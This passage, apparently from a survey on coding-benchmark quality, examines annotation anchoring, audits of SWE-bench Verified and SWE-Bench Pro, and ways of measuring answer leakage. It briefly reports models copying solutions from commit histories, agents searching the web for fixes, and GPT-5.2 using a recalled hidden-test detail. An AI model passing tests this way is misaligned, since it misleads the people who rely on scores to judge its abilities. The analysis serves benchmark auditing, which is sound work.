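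Other studies found weaker effects. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted about 70% of the suggestions, a rate that stayed stable as they continued, and corrected many of the model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) tested drafts that label the role each phrase plays in a sentence. Annotators accepted only 6.6% of them unchanged and rejected 19.7%. The drafts saved little time but led to more varied annotations.

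People seem to reject obviously poor drafts and adopt plausible ones. E2EDev's reviewers changed about half of the drafted scenarios, so they weren't approving everything. But this correction rate doesn't show how many errors they missed or what they would have written without the drafts.

### Planting known errors

One way to find out how many errors reviewers miss is to plant some. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The team had written the figures itself and knew which were wrong. How often people noticed depended on the type of error:

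- A wrong digit: 82%
- A figure from the wrong year or category: about 77%
- A figure that broke the rules for what to count: 31%

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so people didn't have to remember them. A typo in a requirement is like the first type. A test script that runs without errors but checks the wrong thing is probably closer to the third.

A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. When workers had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, they marked fewer figures, including fewer that were actually right, so their accuracy barely changed. E2EDev's annotators also had to fix what they flagged, which could have made them less likely to report small problems. Everyone in the experiment saw a draft, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made without one.

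Benchmark builders can use the same method during a real review and remove the planted errors afterwards. Suppose they plant 40 errors and the reviewers catch 28, or 70%. If the reviewers also find 70 real errors, there were probably about 100 in total, so about 30 remain. But with only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 55% to 82%, so between 15 and 57 real errors could remain.

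The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, reviewers who found 70 errors would have missed about 15 if all the errors were like the wrong digits, but about 156 if all of them broke a rule. Builders should therefore plant several types of error. For E2EDev, these could include a requirement that gives the length of a highlight as 250 milliseconds instead of 150, and a script with an empty step like the one in the virtual piano test.

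### Judging before seeing the draft

Reviewers can avoid anchoring by making their own judgement first. This may matter for models as well as people. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a small pilot that used Claude Opus 4.6 in three successive roles. A worker looked for problems in three samples, a verifier confirmed or rejected each finding, and a director made the final decision. The verifier and the director could both see the earlier conclusions. The verifier confirmed all 15 problems the worker reported, and the director accepted them all, so the F1 score stayed at 0.329.

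Song attributes this to the shared conclusions and cites earlier experiments where reviews in a fresh session worked better. The pilot can't confirm that explanation because the verifier always saw the findings. The same model filled all three roles, so it might have repeated its mistakes anyway. A low F1 score can also come from problems the worker missed, which a verifier that only confirms or rejects findings can't fix.

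Still, builders of multi-agent annotators shouldn't assume that a checking agent provides a second opinion. The agent's judgment is better supported when it gets new evidence. For example, the test analyst in SWE-Builder runs the tests and reads the results instead of just assessing another agent's reasoning.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a sentence reveals about its speaker, annotators see the model's answer only after giving their own. The model's answer is still useful at that point. In a comparison that focused on disagreements, the labels annotators had given during routine work were nearly always right, but in many categories the annotators had missed about half of the cases. The model found some of these, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!" for a vegetarian speaker.

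For a benchmark, a reviewer could read the requirement and write down what a test should check before opening the draft. A reviewer who had written "the right sound plays" would probably look for that step in the piano script. Writing the checks first uses up some of the time that the draft saves. Doing it for only a random sample of items would take less time, and comparing the results with the ordinary review would show how much the drafts influence reviewers.

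Berzak and colleagues suggest using disagreement between programs to decide when to show a draft. People would review the shared answer where several programs agree, and start from scratch where they differ. Their results support this. The judge preferred the human alternative in 74% to 85% of cases when a reviewer had approved a label that only one program produced, but in only 52% to 58% when both programs had produced it.

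In the consensus study by Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers saw the models' answers on the disputed items, where drafts are least reliable. Hiding the answers until the reviewer has decided would be an easy change.

### When the drafting model takes the test

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft E2EDev, and also tested GPT-4o on the finished benchmark. Drafting a benchmark might give a model an advantage on it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write translation tests and grade the answers, and found that each model ranked itself first. Writing the tests and grading the answers each contributed to the bias, which was larger when a model did both. Each model's texts were similar in style even when the instructions asked for variety, and more varied texts reduced the bias. *Silencer* (2025) concludes that models' bias towards themselves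 when they write a benchmark has several causes.

E2EDev is probably less exposed to this. Test scripts rather than a model grade the answers, the required behaviour comes from existing programs, and people rewrote many of the scenarios. But GPT-4o chose most of the behaviour to test and drafted the descriptions, and it may follow descriptions in its own wording more accurately. It may also overlook the same unusual case when it drafts the tests and when it builds the application, so the omission would not lower its score.

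None of this shows how large the effect is for code. Builders could measure it by having two models, A and B, each draft half of the items, and then testing both on both halves:

bias = ((A's lead over B on A's items) + (B's lead over A on B's items)) / 2

If A is simply the better model, it leads on both halves, so B's lead on its own items is negative and the two leads tend to cancel out when averaged. In the experiment by Berzak and colleagues, Turbo led by 4.3 points on its own key and RBG by 3.5 on its own, which averages to a bias of 3.9 points, although the two programs were equally good on the human key. Splitting the drafting this way would add little to the cost of a benchmark, since people would review the same number of items.

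## What later audits found in human-verified benchmarks

Three developers had accepted each task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024, and people had rewritten the descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro to fit the tests. Later audits still found many faulty tasks in both. By then, the auditors had thousands of solutions written by models, so they could check whether patches that the tests had rejected were actually wrong.

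### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were holding it back, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

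| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Underspecified prompt | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has overly strict tests. A user reported that pyreverse, Pylint's program for drawing class diagrams, ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the issue doesn't include that name. Even a correct solution causes an import error if it lacks a function with that name, and none of the tests in that file run. Both the automatic filter in the original SWE-bench and OpenAI's three reviewers let this task through.

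OpenAI's example of an underspecified prompt is a SymPy task about the function nthroot_mod, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues with the function. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains only the one about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

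### What the audit implies for all 500 tasks

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the sample probably contains a higher share of flawed tasks than the full benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. If the engineers judged those correctly, 16.4% is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

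Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. They counted a task as having overly strict tests only if both models flagged it, which happened for 117 tasks (23%). One of these tasks involves a Django form field that crashed when someone entered a very large year. The issue requires only a fix for the crash, but the test also requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returns what the user typed would fail.

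On 206 tasks with known answers, the two judges together caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The rate of wrong flags may be higher across the whole benchmark, because the known fair tasks were ones that nearly every leading agent had solved, and borderline tasks are probably harder to judge.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, all from the 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard. Of these patches, 61% now passed. Loosening a test can let wrong patches through, so they tried the same on tasks that neither judge had flagged. There, 29% of failed patches passed when Claude was forced to loosen the tests. Some of the 61% are probably wrong as well, but the difference suggests that many of the flags were right. Counting all of the newly passing patches would add 33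 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points.

OpenAI's selection was also likely to miss tasks with low-coverage tests. If a task's tests accepted almost any solution, o3 would pass it every time, and the task would never reach the engineers.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Other researchers looked for these tasks by examining patches that had passed. Their estimates vary widely:

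| Study | How it found wrong patches | Passing patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench+ (Aleithan and colleagues, 2024) | People read 251 patches from one agent | 12.75% |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | Ran the projects' remaining tests on 877 patches from three agents | 7.8% |
| The same study | Also wrote new tests and inspected a sample by hand | About 11% |
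| *SWE-ABS* | Wrote tests aimed at nearly correct patches, for 11,041 patches from 30 agents | 19.8% |

The first row covers the original SWE-bench, and the others cover SWE-bench Verified. The first row's figure comes from a summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), which adds that the issue text already contained the complete solution in about a third of the 251 cases.

One easily fixed cause is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* reports that running the other test files as well lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. In one Django task, a patch changed how Django encodes session data in an old format. It passed the benchmark, but a test in another file showed that it was incompatible with the existing decoding function.

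Finding the remaining wrong patches requires new tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write them, then ran each one on the gold patch and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers reviewed every case where the results differed. One task, from the charting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. The original test removes values from both coordinates at once. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each coordinate's list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it passed the original test but failed when only one coordinate was missing.

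Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. They also found faults in the software that reads the test results. When Django printed a test's name and result on separate lines, for example, the software could mistake a comment for the name. More than half of the tasks had at least one error in their lists of tests. The researchers identified 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct because of weak tests or these reading errors. Correcting the results changed the ranking of 24.4% of the leaderboard entries.

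### When nobody can say whether a patch is right

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* used a model to write tests that would distinguish a passing patch from the gold patch by passing on one and failing on the other. The tests showed that 29.6% of passing patches behave differently from the gold patch. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour on which the patches differed.

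The 11% estimate counts none of the undecided cases as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 30%. Closer review may not fully narrow this range. If an issue allows two behaviours, a test that requires one of them is too strict, but a test that accepts both may let through behaviour the developers would not have wanted.

*SWE-ABS*, which has the most demanding tests, shows why it can be hard to judge whether a stricter test is fair. It uses mutation testing to find gaps in the existing tests, then has a model write new tests to close them. In one Django task, the developers rewrote the code that passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the gold patch converts it first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so patches from 25 agents passed without the conversion. Those patches would fail if the password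 were set as a number. A careful developer might think of that, but the issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, asks only for the rewrite.

The researchers found that their method's new tests were tied too closely to the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected those tests by hand before calculating their results. If they had left those tasks out instead, the share of rejected patches would have been 15.2%, so most of the finding doesn't depend on the corrections. But they were judging their own tests, and the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified had also believed its tests were mostly fair.

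The stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth. The second-place agent dropped from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. All 30 agents changed position. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so how weak a benchmark looks depends heavily on how thoroughly auditors test it.

### Two errors in the same score

On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points, and Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests raised them by 6.6 to 12. Both studies used the 30 highest-ranked submissions, though not necessarily the same ones. If both are roughly right, the errors largely offset each other, and a typical score was about 3 to 8 points too high. This estimate is rough because some tasks have both faults and neither study applied both corrections.

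The rankings can be unreliable even if the average is reasonable. In the data behind *SWE-ABS*, the top five agents were within 2.4 points of each other. The correction for strict tests alone differed by up to 5.4 points between submissions, and the correction for weak tests lowered the first agent's score by 16.6 points and the second's by 12. A lead of one or two points on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

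### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, argued against the switch. Its writer had used Claude to check 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely covered the requested feature. One task requires changing the forum software NodeBB to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the task's tests supply an email address.

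Another task requires a wrong answer. It comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, which has an operator that checks whether a value is missing from a list. The developers had accidentally made it identical to the operator that checks whether the value is present. They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is missing from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects the answer "false", so a model that implements the operator correctly will fail.

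OpenAI published its own audit in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

- Investigator agents inspected the repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
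- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers had to judge each task from its description, tests and gold patch before they could see the pipeline's analysis, which limits anchoring. Their categories overlapped with the pipeline's in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents chose for 4.1%.

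This is stronger evidence than a single model's opinion, but the design had gaps. The other 445 tasks never received the full review. If 5% of them were broken, that would add about 22 to either total. The engineers saw only tasks that had already been flagged, and OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in sound tasks to see how often the engineers would wrongly call one broken. "Not broken" wasn't their most common verdict on any flagged task, which could mean that the filter was very accurate or that the engineers expected to find faults.

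OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because it found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### How models pass broken tasks

In eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the top-scoring model must also have passed some broken ones. Its score corresponds to 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, which means the model passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

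A broken task is not necessarily impossible, because OpenAI's definition includes low-coverage tests, which make a task easier to pass. By the engineers' figure of 9.4%, about 69 tasks have such tests.

A model can also pass an overly strict test by luck or good judgement, for example by following the project's conventions and choosing the same solution as the developers. Aggarwal and Hu give some evidence for this. Their judges flagged four of the tasks that were supposed to be fair, because the tests required a particular order, error message, array shape or internal data type that the issue did not specify. Nearly all of the leading agents still passed them.

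The model may also know or find the original fix. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training. The total score doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributed. Finding out would require reading the passing patches for the broken tasks and sorting them by explanation.

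### Datacurve's estimate

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests give the wrong verdict. In May 2026, it took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on them, three times each. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem. As VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. (Datacurve itself rounds the SWE-Bench Pro figures to 8% and 25%.)

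Errors of this size would change what a score means. If a model truly solves a share s of the tasks, its expected score is:

measured score = 0.76 × s + 0.085 × (1 − s)

A model that solves 90% of the tasks would score about 69%, and one that solves 70% would score about 56%. The benchmark would therefore understate the true gap between them, showing 13.5 points instead of 20.

By the same formula, a perfect model would score 76%, which is less than the 80.3% that OpenAI reported. The error rates therefore can't be the same for every model. The strongest models may be better at guessing what a test requires, or may have got some answers elsewhere. Datacurve's sample may also have contained unusually many broken tasks. The 900 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro cover only 30 tasks, and if 30% of the whole benchmark is broken, a random sample of that size could easily contain anywhere from 5 to 13 broken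 tasks.

The exact figures need caution because the judge was a model and Datacurve had an interest in the result, but their direction fits the other evidence. One plausible reason for DeepSWE to do better is that its tests did not come from existing pull requests. Datacurve commissioned 113 new tasks for it, according to AI Engineer (2026), which hosted a talk on the benchmark.

### Repairing the benchmark

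Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, released a repaired version in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to 480 of the 731 public tasks. The team repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
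| The description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but half of it comes from problems with the grading software. In many tasks, for example, the software ran the whole project's tests when it needed only a few, and sometimes ran out of time or memory. The rows for unstated requirements, contradictions and missing coverage are closer to what OpenAI was looking for, and together they contain 190 tasks, or 26%, near the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents found.

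One repaired task comes from vuls, a vulnerability scanner. The original description said to use an application's folder name if it had no other name, so two of the tested agents reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the gold patch removes the ".app" ending, which the new description mentions. In a discarded task from Flipt, the tests checked only what happens when a new storage feature fails. A model could pass with one function that never finds anything and another that does nothing, much like the silent piano in E2EDev.

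In the last round of automated checks, models compared descriptions with tests, analysed failed attempts and flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often when a model had claimed that the description gave the solution away. OpenAI's engineers had cleared no flagged tasks, going by the most common verdict on each. The two groups checked for somewhat different faults, and Scale AI was reviewing its own benchmark, so either group could have been too strict or too lenient.

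If the tests were at fault, Dan and colleagues usually discarded the task; they did not change tests to match a description. If the description was incomplete, one engineer corrected it and a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the tests. This is a much better check than asking someone whether the text looks complete, but one passing solution doesn't show that every correct solution would pass.

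Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, failing only about four. The weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. These results suggest that the remaining tests seldom reject a strong model's correct solutions. However, the comparison slightly favors Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Scale AI looked for unfair tests by studying those two models' failures, so it was more likely to repair tasks that had been unfair to them than tasks that had been unfair only to another model.

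The high scores also don't show that the accepted patches are correct. The repairs addressed missing coverage in only 34 tasks, about 5% of the original set. When *SWE-ABS* applied its stronger tests to 150 of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. Running those tests on the repaired version would show how much of the 99.4% remains.

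A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from publicly reported problems, revised 102 tasks, and checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks again. At least three public versions of the benchmark now exist, so a score is hard to interpret unless the developer names the version used.

### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score should also publish:

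- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the builders did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if part of the benchmark is known to be cleaner.

Ganhotra is concerned about people who choose AI tools. An engineering manager may see "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganise a team around the product without learning that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct work and that OpenAI has abandoned it. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how they were checked.

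The second score could make a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best submissions solve an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the others. Their overall average is about 75%, so leaving out the flagged tasks would raise it by 13 points. Part of the increase would come from removing harder tasks, but the gap between flagged and unflagged tasks is more than 50 points even among tasks of similar difficulty. Everyone would have to use the same list of clean tasks, because otherwise developers could choose the list that suited their model.

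Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its July audit without the verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't check its 30% figure or calculate scores that exclude the broken tasks. By contrast, Aggarwal and Hu could measure their judges' accuracy partly because OpenAI released every reviewer's labels for SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

Publishing the details also has a drawback, because future models can learn the hidden tests' unstated requirements from them. A model trained on OpenAI's February post, for example, will have been shown that the Pylint task needs a function called get_annotation. Auditors could limit this by releasing each task's verdict and type of flaw while keeping the missing detail private. That would be enough to calculate a second score, but outsiders would have to find the flaw themselves to check the verdict.

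## How answers leak to models and how leakage is measured

The overly strict tests that auditors found increase the advantage of a model that has already seen the developers' fix. A benchmark score doesn't show how much of it comes from leaked answers. Researchers have tried to find out by questioning models about the tasks, disguising familiar code, removing tasks whose solutions were public, and comparing passing patches with the developers' fix.

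### Routes to the answer

Four routes run through training:

- **The fixed code.** Once a project merges a repair, every later copy of the project contains it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified's gold patches in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models that ends in September 2023.
- **Text about the fix.** Issue threads, pull request discussions and release notes can name a new function or setting without showing the code.
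- **Copies of the benchmark.** People repost the tasks and gold patches in other repositories and datasets.
- **Training tasks from the same repositories.** Developers train models on thousands of repair tasks made in much the same way as the test. A training set that leaves out the test tasks can still include neighbouring changes to the same files.

Two more operate during the test:

- **Answers left in the task.** Some issues already suggest the repair, and a badly prepared test environment can contain traces of it. Wu and colleagues looked at 61 tasks that all ten leading submissions solved although the fix had probably not been in the training data. In 21 of them, the issue gave a hint about the solution.
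- **Web search.** Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a Scale AI benchmark of code questions, test writing and refactoring, checked whether agents had looked for solutions online. They found such searches in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed anyway.

The first route is the hardest to close. To close it completely, a developer would have to exclude every version of Django released since the fixes from the training data, and the resulting model would have little information about the Django that people use today.

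### Sending tasks to a model for annotation

Pre-annotation can also leak answers, because builders send their material to a company that trains models. An ordinary test run gives the provider only the issue and the old repository, but a model that drafts or checks a benchmark often receives the answer as well. For E2EDev, GPT-4o read the source code of every project and wrote the tests. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to find candidates for a set of 60 bugs in distributed systems (software that runs as several cooperating processes), and Claude Opus 4.6 to write debugging notes for each bug.

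Whether this leaks anything depends on the provider's data terms when the builders sent the material. These terms cover whether the company may train on what customers submit, how long it keeps the text and who can read it. They can differ between a consumer chatbot and a paid API, even for the same model, so a builder who names the drafting model should also state the terms.

This route adds very little leakage if a benchmark's builders publish it anyway. It matters most for private tasks, which are useful only while outsiders haven't seen them. Only later models could learn from the drafts, since the model that wrote them had already finished training.

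Yan and colleagues did check for a different advantage, that Claude models might make better use of notes written by Claude. They found no sign of this, since the notes raised the pass rate on the hardest bugs by 12.9 points for Opus 4.6 and 25.8 for GPT 5.4, with a median gain of 16.1 across ten models. But Opus 4.6 already had the highest score without the notes, so it had less room to improve.

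### Asking models what they remember

For its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models on every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried different instructions and openings for the other model's answer, adjusting to the responses. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

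All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others.

Gemini's output is the most convincing evidence of leakage because the answer couldn't be worked out from the prompt. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini produced a summary of the issue and the complete gold patch, including the line numbers. The patch changes one symbol in each of two regular expressions so that a username can't end with a line break.

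GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of the title of an issue about stopping a Django login function from querying the database when the username is missing. It answered that the fix returns early if the username or password is missing. The hint doesn't mention the password, so this detail probably came from memory. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two new lines in the wrong place. In the real fix, the function first checks whether the username arrived under another label, such as "email". GPT-5.2's version returns before that check, so a valid login would fail on a site that uses email addresses as usernames if the calling code labelled the address "email" instead of "username".

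Claude's example is weaker. When asked about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix, and any agent attempting the task can read them in the repository. The question had also mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion. The quotation shows that Claude had seen Astropy's source code, but not that it knew the solution.

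### The edit_only case

OpenAI also caught GPT-5.2 using its memory during a task. The hidden tests for one Django task need edit_only, a setting that Django added in version 4.1 and that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", that the repository might predate it, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

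This is better evidence of an unfair advantage than a recited patch, because the model had memorized the one detail that a solver without prior knowledge would lack. That detail needn't have come from the benchmark. OpenAI points to Django's release notes, and a model must learn such settings to write code for current versions of Django. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would therefore not have removed the advantage.

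### What a recall probe can count

OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for a similar experiment in which people questioned the models. Experts revealed each issue to the model piece by piece and noted whether its answers contained task details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

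The 18% is the safer figure because the larger one includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, or described the logic of the repair. A capable model can often infer these after reading enough of the issue.

A failed probe doesn't show that a task is clean, since a different question might have exposed leakage. This limitation also affects comparisons between benchmarks. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination when it probed SWE-Bench Pro than when it probed SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch from SWE-Bench Pro. But SWE-Bench Pro's patches are much longer than most in SWE-bench Verified, and a long patch is much harder to reproduce in full, even for a model that has seen it just as often.

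### Does a remembered patch explain a pass?

A model that can recite a fix has seen it, but it may not have needed that memory to solve the task. For example, the username repair changes a single symbol in two places, and a good model could probably find it without having seen it.

The effect on the score depends on how many of the remembered tasks the model would otherwise have failed:

inflation = share of tasks remembered × share of those it would have failed without the memory

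Suppose a model remembers 18% of the tasks and passes every task it remembers. If it would have solved 80% of those tasks anyway, its score is 0.18 × 0.2 = 3.6 percentage points too high. If it would have solved only 30%, its score is 0.18 × 0.7 = 12.6 points too high. A recall probe estimates the share of tasks the model remembers, but not the share of those it would have solved anyway.

Song tried to observe directly whether a model recalls a memorised answer or works through the problem, by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each in separate sessions. The test assumes that a memorised answer should be the same every time, while a solution the model works out will vary.

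On the two Django tasks from OpenAI's examples, Claude wrote the same patch in all five sessions, taking about five seconds and giving no reasoning. The patches fitted the original files and passed the tests, even though the model had not seen the repository. On the Astropy task that Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted from, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem each time and wrote varied patches that had little in common with the gold patch. Song counts this task as a false alarm. That result is consistent with the quoted lines not being the solution, although the two experiments used different versions of Claude.

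Song reports a perfect separation between remembered and reasoned solutions, with a probability of about 1% that it arose by chance. That calculation is circular because Song grouped the tasks partly by the same behaviour that was then found to separate the groups. The Astropy task was a suspected case before the experiment, but Song moved it to the "genuine" group because of how Claude behaved, and moved another task the other way.

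Another possible explanation is that the tasks are easy. A simple bug may have only one sensible fix, which a model will write every time, whether or not it has seen that fix before. Song chose the comparison tasks partly because fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards solved them, so answers to those tasks should vary more. A better comparison would use easy tasks from after the model's training cutoff. Even so, the patches that Claude fitted correctly to files it had not seen are hard to explain without memory.

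### Finding the file from the issue alone

A model may have memorized where a fix belongs even if it can't reproduce the fix. In the file-location test, a model is given the issue but not the repository and has to name the file that needs to change. According to Song's summary of a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on other repositories.

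The 53% shows how much a model can infer from an issue. Some issues include an error message with a file name, and many projects name their files after what the files do. Only the additional 23 points suggest special familiarity with the SWE-bench projects.

A model could also locate the right file because it is familiar with the project, without knowing the answer to the task. An experienced Django developer could name the file that validates usernames. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing models on issues from the same projects written after the models' training cutoffs. If a model located the files for these issues just as well, it would know the project but not necessarily the tasks. Both percentages are the highest that any model reached, so the typical gap could be larger or smaller.

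### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, which changes how a repository looks to an agent but not what the program does. It makes four kinds of change:

1. A model rewords the issue, and another model and a person check that the meaning is the same.
2. Software replaces the project's own names for files, functions and classes. For example, Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite. The software translates the agent's commands back before running them.
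3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within the files that the gold patch changes.
4. A model rewrites the code near the bug so that it behaves the same but looks different.

For the last two, software runs the tests to confirm that the existing features still work and the bug is still there. Each figure below is an average over three disguised versions, and gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in a single attempt (Pass@1) or the change in it:

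| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repository | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 0 | 0 | −2.0 points |
| Names replaced | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Code reordered | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four changes | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model's score, that of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

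Rewording the issue has little effect, which suggests that the models don't depend on recognising the exact text of a task. Replacing the names accounts for most of the loss and also makes agents search much more. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. Across the benchmark, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code.

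Chen and colleagues conclude that strong scores depend partly on memorised surface details. The results support this, but new names could also make the code harder to understand for someone who has never seen it. A newcomer can guess from "QuerySet", but not from "LedgerSuite", that the class involves database queries. The same changes also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-QA, a separate set of questions about three other repositories, by 4.6 points out of 100. Remembered SWE-bench patches can't explain that drop, although the model may have known those three repositories too.

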